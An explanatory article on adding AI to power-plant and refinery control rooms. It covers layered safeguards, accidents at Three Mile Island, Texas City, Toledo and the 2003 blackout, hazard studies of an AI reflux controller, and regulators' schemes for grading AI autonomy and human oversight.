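# AI in power-plant and refinery control rooms: safety assurance and human override

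## How a control room keeps a plant safe, and where AI is being added

In a control room, a small team of operators monitors and controls a power station, a refinery or a chemical plant. Screens show them temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and they change the process by sending commands to valves, pumps and heaters. Computers make most of these adjustments. In a large plant, they usually form a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers spread through the site with shared operator screens. Separate equipment shuts the process down if it nears a dangerous limit.

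Companies are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to control rooms. Some systems look for faults in sensor data, others answer operators' questions or suggest what to do, and in a few plants a learned controller moves the valves itself. How much harm a wrong output can do depends largely on the plant's existing safeguards, so this section describes those first.

### One fault, from control loop to relief valve

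A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Heat enters at the bottom through a heat exchanger called the reboiler and leaves at the top through the condenser, which turns rising vapour back into liquid. A column holds a great deal of energy, and *Instrumented Protective Systems for Distillation Operations* (2010) warns that failures can overpressure it, which could be catastrophic. If cooling stops while heating continues, the vapour stops condensing and the pressure rises.

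In *Assessment of Operators' Response Time on Safe Operation of Distillation Columns*, Mukharror, Harun and colleagues (2021) used a plant's as-built documents to simulate this fault, a sudden loss of cooling water to the condenser, for a real column in a Malaysian refinery complex. The column handles light gases, mainly ethane, propane and propylene, at no more than 18.3 barg (bar above atmospheric pressure). Three reboilers heat it, one with steam and two with hot streams from another unit.

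The pressure control loops respond first. In such a loop a transmitter measures the pressure, a controller compares the reading with a target (the set point), and a valve moves to close the gap. The usual rule for how far the valve should move is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the command to the valve and $e$ is the error, the difference between the reading and the set point. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants $K$ for each loop. In the Malaysian column, the control system responds to rising pressure by closing a bypass valve and opening a valve to the flare, where the plant burns off unwanted gas. Both actions are appropriate,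 but they cannot make up for the failed condenser, and the pressure keeps rising.

The control loop does not count as a safeguard. *Control systems*, a technical guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that companies install process control mainly for economic reasons and should treat its failure as one way an accident can start.

The alarm comes next. Many plants set two levels, "high" and "high-high", and in this column the high-high alarm sounds at 20.5 barg, about seven minutes after the cooling water fails. An alarm does not change the process itself, so its value depends on what an operator can do in response and on the measurement behind it. An article in the refining trade magazine PTQ (*Q3 2022 Issue*, 2022) notes that if a single DCS transmitter drives the alarm and fails, the operator never gets the alert. If the same transmitter also feeds the control loop,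 a reading stuck at 18 barg would hold the valves still, keep the alarm silent and show the operator a normal pressure while the true pressure climbed. Mukharror and colleagues do not credit the high-high alarm as an independent protection layer, meaning a safeguard that can stop the accident whatever has happened to the others.

The operator now has about two minutes to isolate the column before the relief valves open. Staff out in the plant could not act in that time, but an operator in the control room can do it by pressing a switch on the control board, and the refinery's operating procedure now requires this within two minutes of the alarm. For a second column downstream, the limit is one minute. Both limits are much shorter than the ten minutes given as very likely to be acceptable in EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems that the paper uses as a benchmark. HSE assumes that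 even in a well-designed system, an operator will typically fail to take the correct action once in every ten demands.

A trip automatically shuts down equipment when a measurement passes a limit. In this column, it cuts the steam to one reboiler at 20.5 barg, the same pressure that sets off the alarm. Where a plant relies on a trip for safety, the trip normally belongs to a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves, so the stuck transmitter in the control loop does not affect it. Designers also make the system fail safe, so a spring moves the valve to its shutdown position if the signal, electricity or compressed air is lost. The same system may contain interlocks, which are fixed logic that blocks an action that could start a hazard, such as opening one valve while another is still open. In the Malaysian case, the trip slows the event but does not end it, because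 the other two reboilers keep heating the column.

The relief valves open at 21.3 barg, about nine minutes after the fault. *There are dozens of ways to overpressure a distillation column*, by the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, describes the basic design, in which a spring holds down a disc until the force of the pressure exceeds that of the spring. The disc then pops open and vents the vessel. The valve has no sensor or software that could fail. The American pressure-vessel code requires such valves on every column, and Kenexis credits them for the good safety record of columns in general. However, in the simulation, all five valves open together, then close once the pressure falls. Feed and heat are still arriving, so the pressure builds again. Repeated cycling can damage the valves, so somebody still has to isolate the column.

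Two safeguards need more than separate sensors to be independent. According to HSE, they can also share wiring routes, logic, power supplies, instrument air, maintenance procedures and the people who carry them out. A fault in any of these can disable both safeguards at once, which engineers call a common cause failure. Physical separation helps, and so does using different types of device, since a spring and an electronic circuit seldom fail for the same reason.

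Management can undo all of these layers of protection. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) describes a plant that handled a slurry which tended to solidify if it stopped moving. On the day of the accident, the pressure control was in manual, the high-pressure interlock was bypassed, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they had leaked after earlier openings. The three layers were separate on paper, but the same habit of keeping production going had removed them all. The accident caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. An AI adviser can also seem to be a separate layer when it isn't. If it takes its pressure reading from the DCS, a faulty DCS transmitter will make both the screen and the adviser wrong, and an operator who turns to the adviser for a second opinion will get one based on the same bad reading.

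### What board operators do

The board operator, also called the console operator, works at the control room screens. During normal operation, the operator mostly supervises the process by watching trends, changing set points when the production plan or product analysis requires it, answering alarms, and talking to the field operators who walk the plant. Many refineries also run advanced process control (APC), software that uses a model of the process to set the targets of many PID loops at once and keep a unit close to its most profitable limits. The operator decides when to switch APC on and when conditions no longer suit it.

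Start-up and shutdown require more hands-on work. Some plants automate the sequence, and in others operators follow a written procedure. The order and pace of the steps matter. In University of Waterloo's *Operation safety*, a teaching page for a distillation column, the operator first shuts off the controllers for the feed and product flows, then reduces the heat gradually. Cutting the heat suddenly can lower the pressure below atmospheric and draw in air while the chemicals are still hot. Turning everything off is therefore not always safe, which matters when designing a stop button for an AI controller.

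During an upset, a disturbance that pushes the process away from normal, the operator has to work out what has happened while it is still happening. According to Automation Forum's *Safety measures for a control system*, operators usually check instruments that can be read only in the field, judge which sensors to believe, and put the controller in manual and set the valve by hand. The field readings give them information that a computer lacks, because it has only the signals wired to it. Alarms can help, but one failure may set off dozens of them, called an alarm flood, which can hinder the operator. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from Norway's Halden project, which studies people and technology in nuclear control rooms, notes that operators often read the alarms as a pattern instead of one by one, to get an overview of the plant's state.

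Control-room work differs a good deal between plants. A nuclear station commonly runs for long periods at steady output, with licensed operators who follow detailed procedures. Its reactor still needs cooling after a shutdown because the fuel continues to give off heat. Bye describes a nuclear safety system that relies on diverse equipment, analogue backup and formal methods of checking, in an industry that has been wary of using even ordinary digital electronics for safety. Coal and gas stations have no reactor to cool, but many change their output as the grid requires. *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?*, by the control-system supplier Emerson, says that wind and solar generation and fast-changing demand have made operation less predictable.

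In a refinery, the variation tends to come from the feed. Crude oils differ, and because each unit's product is the next unit's raw material, a disturbance in one unit can spread to others. Disturbances can also spread through shared heat, as when the Malaysian column takes heat from the unit upstream. Chemical plants have the same problem. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, describes a continuous distillation in which changes in temperature, feed composition and heat all affect product quality and energy use. If a model was trained on one crude oil or one level of output, its training data may be of little use when either changes.

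### Why plants want AI

Suppliers usually give retirements and alarms as the reasons for adding AI. The chief executive of Nuclearn (2026), which sells AI to nuclear plants, calls alarm fatigue and the loss of knowledge as experienced engineers retire two of the industry's biggest risks. He has a product to sell, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, also mentions the difficulty of keeping knowledge as the workforce changes. It gives cost as another motive, since operation and maintenance make up a significant share of a nuclear plant's running costs. In refining, BIC Magazine's *AI advances take safety to new heights* reports that Chevron and Honeywell agreed in October 2024 to develop software that guides operators through their response to alarms. Saving energy is a further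 reason in distillation, where a controller that holds product quality more tightly can avoid wasting heat.

### Three kinds of AI

The oldest kind of AI in plant use is a model that learns normal behaviour from sensor data. Engineers train it on records from healthy operation until it can predict what each sensor should read, given all the others. It then compares the prediction $\hat{x}$ with the actual reading $x$ and raises an alert when the difference, $|x - \hat{x}|$, stays above a threshold. This catches problems that a fixed alarm limit misses. For example, a column pressure of 18 barg can be within limits but wrong for the amount of heat going in. The cause could be the process or the sensor itself. Verdantix's *Nuclear's comeback needs a two-way power exchange with AI* describes the use of such tools at the Limerick nuclear station in the United States to find sensors that had drifted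 out of calibration. Bye traces related work at Halden back to the 1990s. The IAEA expects these models to perform worse the further conditions move from those in the training data, and records are thinnest for start-ups and rare upsets.

In reinforcement learning, software learns to control a process by trial. At each step it observes the state of the process, takes an action such as moving a valve, and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials, often in a simulator, it adjusts how it chooses actions to raise the expected total of future rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a column, the reward might combine product purity with a penalty for steam. Engineers choose the reward formula, and training does not protect anything they leave out of it. Bye gives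 an example from the chemical industry in which a learned controller manages a tank level that classic PID control could not control. He thinks engineers can test and trust such a controller more easily if they confine it to a few inputs and outputs and keep a separate safety system behind it.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text in reply to requests in ordinary language. In a plant they mostly search and summarise manuals, procedures and maintenance records. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies in seven countries, notes that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Bye contrasts this with other machine learning, where engineers can to some extent check that the same input gives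 the same output. Language models can also hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently. One response is to leave the diagnosis to another tool. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes research at Argonne National Laboratory that joins an existing fault-diagnosis program to generative AI, which presents the findings clearly to operators.

### Four functions, from detecting to moving valves

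The danger an AI system poses depends more on its function in the plant than on the kind of AI it is. The same language model may be used to look up a pump manual or to tell an operator which valve to close.

Detection is the most limited function. The AI flags what looks abnormal, and people find out why. Nuclearn's Equipment AI, launched in July 2026, links sensor trends with work orders and plant documents so engineers can tell nuisance alarms from real equipment trouble.

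Advisory tools go a step further and suggest likely causes and actions. Emerson's Ovation Virtual Advisor works alongside a power plant's DCS, answering questions in plain language and suggesting troubleshooting steps while the conventional control logic continues to run the process. The most widespread assistant in American nuclear plants, Atomic Canyon's Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, is further removed from plant control. It answers questions from industry documents and cites the records it used. Atomic Canyon (2026) announced in August that the assistant was ready for use across the fleet, and Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) names Constellation Energy, owner of the country's largest nuclear fleet, among its users. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors have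 been offered AI tools this year and that most have accepted. Adoption in nuclear operations is therefore wide, but searching documents is far removed from controlling a reactor. Bye thinks that gap will narrow if plants begin to use such searches in live advice to operators, and he would then apply the same scrutiny as to any other adviser in the control room.

In both functions the AI is advisory, meaning that a person makes every change to the process. Closed-loop AI changes a target or an actuator without a person approving each change.

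APC already sets targets using conventional models. An AI in that position chooses the pressure or temperature targets for the PID loops, and the loops still move the valves. The nearest current example in refining is Forge Plant Cognition, which Honeywell is launching at the Dangote refinery in Lekki, Nigeria, to optimise throughput and yield. Honeywell says it finds constraints and recommends actions, which places it between advising and setting targets. Product names can obscure this distinction. In June, Honeywell introduced another system for the petrochemical company Borouge International. Hydrocarbon Processing reported this under the headline *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), but the word "autonomous" does not specify which commands still need a person's approval.

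An AI that moves actuators directly takes the place of the PID controller. The established example is a reinforcement-learning controller for a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan. Yokogawa (2023), the supplier, announced its adoption and says the plant still uses it. HSE's much older guide calls the use of a learning system for direct process control "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. Nuclear operators are further from using AI this way. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) quotes an expert who says the industry will not let AI "take control" of reactors. Bye can imagine a fully autonomous plant in a very remote place, or on the moon, where the worst accident would harm few people. For ordinary plants, he expects some form of human oversight to remain a requirement.

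## How control-room monitoring has failed, and what AI adds

Operators cannot see inside a column or a reactor, so they depend on instruments and alarms to know what is happening there. In five well-documented accidents, that information was false, missing or more than a person could use. Investigators blamed none of the five on AI, but an AI system takes its data from the same sensors and shows its results on the same screens, so it can inherit all of these faults and add its own.

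### Instruments that showed the wrong thing

On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open and let coolant escape. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The Commission also found that the plant had installed the light in response to an incident a year earlier in which the valve had stuck open.

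A second instrument misled the operators about how much coolant they had. According to an account by BTW Media, they cut back the emergency water supply because the level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the coolant's pressure. Their training had stressed the danger of letting the tank fill completely. But with steam and water mixed in the system, the pressurizer level no longer showed how much coolant was left in the reactor. The operators took about two hours and 22 minutes to close another valve in the line and stop the leak. The emergency cooling had been working, and the Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had left it on. But it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause, and looked instead at what had confused the operators, including the light and their poor training.

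On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery believed a false level reading while starting up a 52-metre distillation column. The column's level transmitter covered only 1.5 metres near the bottom, so even working perfectly it could not have shown how full the column was. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how the board operator, after a misunderstanding about where the products should go, closed the valve through which liquid left the column. Feed went in for more than three hours with nothing coming out, and the level reading on his screen fell as the column filled.

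| Time | Level on screen | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (2.6 m) | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (2.6 m) | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (2.4 m) | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m |

The board operator trusted the reading partly because he expected the level to drop as the column warmed up, as it had in earlier start-ups. A flow meter also showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the column when the true flow was probably zero.

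Several safeguards had already failed. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m., while the night shift was filling the column, and stayed on throughout the incident, so it could not give a second warning. A separate backup level switch never sounded. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been useless for several years because of residue. The column had no automatic device to stop the filling. Operators had reported the faulty transmitter before the start-up, but supervisors put off the repair. The day before the accident, a supervisor told technicians there was no time to finish checking the alarms, then initialled the checks as complete.

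At 12:59 p.m., liquid began to drain from the column. Draining it was the right response, but it came so late that it added to the danger, because the hot liquid warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The column's contents expanded and began to boil, and at about 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top. The relief valves opened as designed, but they discharged into a drum that was too small for the volume and had a stack open to the air. Liquid escaped from the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

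A simple comparison of the column's inflow and outflow could have exposed the false level reading. At 10:10 a.m., the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the column and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was also false, but even at that rate the column would have been gaining about 660 barrels an hour, and it could hold only about 3,700 barrels. The operator's display did not make this imbalance clear.

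An AI trained on the unit's earlier start-ups might also have missed the problem, because it would probably have treated the high liquid level as normal and the heating as gentler than usual. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that most start-ups of the unit had involved high liquid levels in the column. The written procedure limited heating to 50°F an hour, but the temperature had risen by more than 100°F an hour in most of the 19 start-ups of the previous five years. On the day of the accident it rose by 73°F an hour.

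### Alarm floods

The explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 also involved a false valve indication. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The operators' screens gave no overview of the process that would have helped them notice the contradiction, and the number of alarms made their response less effective. The alarms worked, but the operators' response failed because the designers had made it too difficult. HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and a modification to the plant that nobody had properly assessed.

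An alarm flood contributed to another fatal accident 28 years later, at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) counts 3,712 alarms in the twelve hours up to the fire on 20 September 2022, an average of about five a minute. A person can respond to about ten alarms in ten minutes, but the peak was 281, according to AIHA (2024), an American association for workplace health specialists.

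The alarms sounded while naphtha, a light and flammable liquid, was flowing into the wrong part of the plant. A leak that morning had shut down other units. A board operator then opened a valve that sent liquid naphtha to a tower running on vapour only. The tower overflowed through a bypass pipe into a drum that normally held fuel gas for the furnaces and boilers. Two employees, brothers, drained the drum onto the ground as fast as they could, and both died when the vapour caught fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks that with fewer alarms the board operators might have noticed the overflow and stopped it.

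The refinery's hazard studies had already considered this kind of overflow and listed three safeguards: operator action, the furnaces' safety instrumented systems and the relief valves. The last two did not stop liquid from entering the fuel gas system, and the operators had no written instructions for dealing with liquid in the drum. The refinery's present owner has since revised its alarm policy and, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, now tracks alarm floods daily and monthly. The investigators also asked for engineered controls that prevent overfilling without relying solely on people. An AI that sorted the alarms might have helped the operators, but it would not have been such a control.

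### Alarms that stopped without warning

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, failed shortly after 2:14 p.m., according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. The operators' screens then showed no new alarms, just as they would if nothing were wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* says the operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees. The blackout that followed left 50 million people without power. These operators worked in a grid control room, but plant operators depend on alarm software in much the same way.

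FirstEnergy's main computer failed at 2:41 p.m. and its work passed to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. A backup protects against a broken machine, but both machines can stop if they run the same faulty software. Automatic messages went to the company's computer engineers, yet for over an hour nobody in the control room realised the system had failed. When another utility rang about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of it. Its operators relied on outdated information to discount such warnings.

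The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force points out that a company can set up an alarm for the failure of its alarm system, but FirstEnergy had not done so. The rest of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting valid data, so if the operators had known about the fault, they could have gone through the displays by hand, though slowly and with difficulty.

Engineers took about eight weeks to find the fault. The Register (2004) reports that they searched about a million lines of code and had to slow the system down with artificial delays before they could reproduce the crash. The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when parts of a program happen to run in a certain order. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American grid reliability organisation, places responsibility for the blackout with people and organisations and does not accept "the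 alarm processor failed" as a cause. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, found, for example, that FirstEnergy had no procedures to keep its operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. A plant that adds an AI adviser needs such a procedure for the adviser too.

Another failure that afternoon is closer to how an AI system might fail. MISO, which coordinated the grid across much of the Midwest, used a state estimator, software that fits a model of the grid to the available measurements to calculate voltages and flows that are not measured directly. At about 12:15 p.m., its results stopped matching the measurements because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the automatic runs, corrected the model, forgot to turn the runs back on and went to lunch. When staff noticed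 at about 2:40 p.m., the estimator could not reach a solution because another line was out of service, and an operator mistakenly said that this line was in service. The estimator was not fully working again until 4:04 p.m., about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

The estimator at least failed visibly, because it compared its results with measurements and could not reach a solution when the two disagreed too much. A neural network, a common form of learned model, produces a number for any input, even one very different from its training data. Designers who want a warning for unfamiliar inputs have to build it separately.

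### Why a clean record would prove little

Public records don't reliably show how often AI has caused problems in plants. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigates accidental releases that cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. It normally wouldn't investigate if an AI pushed a distillation column towards its pressure limit and the safety trip cut off the steam before anything was released.

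Companies may not investigate such events either. Eight serious releases from the same stack preceded the Texas City explosion, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that neither BP nor the previous owner had investigated them. Some workers feared retaliation if they reported safety problems.

An investigation may also fail to identify AI as the cause. The engineers who diagnosed the fault in the Ohio alarm software could read its code, but a learned model's behaviour comes from numbers set in training, which are much harder to interpret. CISA and its partner agencies warn that this makes errors hard to diagnose, and that a reliable audit trail of the AI's decisions may be hard to produce.

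There are also few systems from which to learn. Sutton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety*, names predictive maintenance, anomaly detection, operator support and document analysis as areas where adoption is accelerating. In most of these uses a person stands between the AI and the process, so they provide little evidence about closed-loop control. Even a perfect record from a small number of plants allows a high accident rate. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per plant per year, the chance of seeing none in $n$ plant-years is

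$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

This chance falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about $3/n$. Suppose ten plants each ran an AI controller for three years without an accident. Those 30 plant-years would still be compatible with a rate of 0.1, or one accident per plant every ten years. No refinery would knowingly accept that rate for major accidents.

### Running a hazard study on an AI function

Past incidents can't supply a full list of failures, so plant staff have to work out in advance how their AI could fail. Process engineers already do this for pipes and vessels with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of engineers and operators takes one quantity at a time, such as a flow, and asks what would happen if it departed from its intended value, using guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to consider each kind of departure. For each one, they record a possible cause, the consequence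 if nobody acts, and the existing safeguards. For an AI function, the quantity is the AI's output, and the team needs someone who knows how the developers trained the model.

In a hypothetical distillation column, an AI sets the reflux flow. Vapour leaves the top of the column, condenses and collects in a drum. A pump returns part of the liquid to the top of the column as reflux, and the rest leaves as product. The reflux runs down against the rising vapour and carries the heavier components back down. More reflux makes the top product purer, but the column then needs more heat. Each minute the AI calculates a new reflux target from temperatures, flows and a product analyser, and an ordinary PID loop moves the valve. The column has relief valves, level alarms on the drum, a pressure trip that cuts the reboiler's steam, and a trip that stops the pump if the drum runs low.

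| Reflux target | Possible cause | Consequence if nobody acts | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | A temperature sensor at the top of the column reads high | The column floods with liquid; the drum empties and the pump runs dry | Low-level alarm and pump trip |
| Too low | The analyser reports a purer product than the column is making | Product quality falls; the drum overfills, liquid backs up into the condenser and pressure rises | High-level alarm, pressure trip, relief valves |
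| Late | A slow analyser or an overloaded network | Corrections make the swings in the process larger | An operator who notices the trend |
| Frozen | The AI program hangs and the DCS keeps its last target | No effect until the feed changes, then as for too high or too low | An operator, then the level and pressure safeguards |
| Right for another operating mode | The AI applies its normal target during start-up | The drum empties and the pump runs dry | An operator who switches the AI off; low-level alarm and pump trip |
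| Lost | The server or network fails | The DCS holds the old target, or treats the missing value as zero and stops the reflux | An operator who takes over, then the level and pressure safeguards |

The team should also estimate how fast each consequence would develop. For the drum, the calculation is a balance of what enters and what leaves:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = V - L - D$$

Here $M$ is the mass of liquid in the drum, $V$ the rate at which vapour condenses into it, $L$ the reflux and $D$ the product flow. Suppose 100 tonnes an hour condense, and the AI raises the reflux from 70 tonnes an hour to 130. The drum's level control shuts off the product, so $D$ falls to zero, but the drum still loses 30 tonnes an hour. A drum holding five tonnes would be empty in ten minutes. A fixed upper limit of 90 tonnes an hour on the reflux target would prevent this.

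That limit would not protect the drum during start-up, when perhaps only 40 tonnes an hour condense as the column warms up. A reflux of 70, which is ideal in normal operation, then drains the drum at the same 30 tonnes an hour and empties it in the same ten minutes, even with no product leaving. A check on the target's size would not catch this, because 70 is well within the usual range. The danger at Toledo also came from an ordinary action, opening a valve to a tower, that did not suit the mode in which the tower was running. The team should therefore ask for a rule that turns the AI off whenever the column is in a mode the AI has not been trained and tested for.

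Delay can make the AI correct purity in the wrong direction. If the product's purity rises and falls in a 20-minute cycle and each correction arrives ten minutes late, purity has already swung the other way by then. The AI therefore adds reflux when the column needs less and removes it when the column needs more. A time stamp on each target would let the DCS reject old ones.

A frozen target is harder to notice because a constant reflux looks like good control. A common check is a counter that the AI program advances every cycle. If the counter stops, the DCS switches to the fallback, the conventional control the plant uses without the AI. However, the counter keeps advancing if the program runs normally on data from a stuck sensor, so the input data need a separate check. For a lost signal, the engineers must decide how the DCS should handle a missing value, then test that response by disconnecting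 the AI.

As with the pressure transmitter in the Malaysian column, one stuck level transmitter on the drum could give both the AI and the operator a false reading and keep the alarm from sounding. The pump trip would also fail unless it had its own sensor. A HAZOP usually considers one deviation at a time and can miss failures that occur together, so the team should trace every safeguard back to its sensor.

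Four of the six rows list the operator as a safeguard. HSE assumes that operators typically fail once in every ten demands, but that figure applies to well-designed systems, and Toledo's operators had thousands of alarms to deal with. For each of these rows, the team should ask what else would be on the operator's screens at that moment and how many minutes would remain. If the operator would have ten minutes in the middle of an alarm flood, the plant needs an automatic safeguard.

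The same method works for an advisory AI, but the consequence depends on whether the operator follows the advice. For a fault detector, the team can ask what happens if an alert is missing, false, late or about the wrong equipment.

### Failure modes and how they look to an operator

The table below combines the departures from the hazard study with the risks that CISA and its partners list for AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. It describes typical signs on the console, several of which are easy to mistake for normal operation.

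| Failure mode | What the operator is likely to see |
|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | The AI's result agrees with the screen, and both are wrong |
| False alarm | An alert for which field staff can find no cause |
| Missed fault | No alert, as on a quiet shift |
| Output too high or too low | The process moves steadily away from its target |
| Late output | Swings that grow after each correction |
| Frozen output | A flat line that resembles steady control |
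| Lost output | A bad-signal mark, an old value or a sudden zero |
| Output for another operating mode | A familiar value at the wrong time |
| Conditions absent from training | A precise-looking result while other readings are unusual |
| Simulator error | Valve movements that are too large or too small from the first day |
| Drift | Errors that grow over weeks or months, with more manual corrections |
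| Mismatched data, such as the wrong unit or equipment status | A result that contradicts the state of the plant |
| Invented answer | Fluent instructions that name a step or device that does not exist |
| Over-reliance | Colleagues accept advice without checking other displays |
| Attack on the data or model | A normal screen that disagrees with gauges in the field |

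## Deciding what the AI may do and how much protection to credit to it

After a hazard study has listed the ways an AI function can fail, the plant's engineers and managers decide how much the AI may do. Their decision depends mainly on what happens if the AI is wrong and who or what can stop it in time. A wrong reflux target might cause an hour of poor product in one column and overpressure in another. An operator can check and reject a bad suggestion in ten minutes but not in ten seconds.

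They also have to decide how much protection to credit to the AI in the plant's risk calculations. An AI adviser may help operators on most days and still deserve no credit, because nobody can yet reliably estimate how often it fails.

### Consequence and autonomy

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sort AI systems into four groups by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI decides without a person.

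| | AI helps a person decide | AI decides, with a supervisor or with nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | The most freedom in how to deploy it | People have less time to respond to a fault, so the owner must keep the model up to date and control changes to it |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Someone must check each output thoroughly before using it | The AI must work properly, or more robust equipment must contain its failures |

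Having a person approve each action does not always keep a system on the left side of this table. When failure could affect safety, the regulators ask whether anyone can verify the output within a reasonable time. If an AI adviser wrongly told the operator of the Malaysian column to wait, the operator would have little chance of finding the mistake in two minutes. The refinery should therefore grade such an adviser as if it acted alone, even though a person presses the switch.

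An AI's mistakes can also affect safety beyond the equipment it advises on. The three nuclear regulators describe an AI that studies maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends which jobs to cut. The AI has no connection to the reactor, but less maintenance could cause more unnecessary turbine trips, each followed by a reactor trip, and so more demands on the reactor's safety systems. A refinery could overlook a similar risk if it let an AI postpone work on the cooling-water pumps that serve a column's condenser.

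The regulators' chart is useful for deciding which systems need close study, but they say it does not show how to quantify the risk. A plant still has to calculate how much an AI changes the accident rate.

### How much the AI does by itself

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report that the British safety consultancy wrote for ONR, divides autonomy more finely. It has four levels, which the reflux example can illustrate:

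- **Information:** the AI shows how purity has changed over the last hour, and the operator draws the conclusions.
- **Advice:** it suggests raising the reflux to 75 tonnes an hour, and nothing changes until the operator accepts.
- **Limited control:** it changes the reflux target itself, up to a fixed limit, and the operator can veto the change.
- **Full autonomy:** it plans and carries out a long sequence of actions across several connected systems, such as starting up the whole column, with little oversight.

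Each level is harder to justify than the one before. When limited control gives the AI only one output, engineers can list the ways that output could be wrong, such as too high or too low, though they can't predict when it will be. With full autonomy, Adelard thinks engineers probably couldn't list every sequence of actions the AI might take. A monitor could then react only once the plant was already in an unsafe state. Adelard therefore expects full autonomy to be acceptable only where all possible behaviour is safe, and recommends that researchers develop assurance methods for the other levels first.

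One product may work at several levels of autonomy. An assistant that answers questions about the column gives information, but if it can also write a new target to the DCS, it has limited control as well. The plant should grade each function separately and remove any write access the AI does not need. An AI that moves one valve within a narrow range may do less harm than an adviser that persuades an operator to bypass a trip, so a higher level of autonomy does not always mean more danger.

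### Where the AI stands in relation to the safety system

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from two international standards organisations, defines six usage levels based on how closely the AI is connected to a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. In the table below, the examples for A2 and C come from TR 5469 and the others are illustrations.

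| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A neural network that decides when to trip a column |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | Diagnostics within the safety system |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that generates trip logic |
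| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, where the resulting function makes no automated decisions | A tool that helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An AI that changes how often the safety system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation and control to have no effect on it | A report writer on an isolated computer |

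The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods to fill the gap. For Class III, no sufficient methods are known. Deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III, even if the ordinary software that runs them belongs to Class I.

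These classes make a large difference at levels A1 to C, where a Class III model has no accepted route to sufficient risk reduction. At level D, a plant can use any class of AI and rely on conventional risk reduction. It is also the only level where the scheme allows a model to keep learning while in use. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim level D, and assessors should ask for evidence that the AI has no effect on the safety function.

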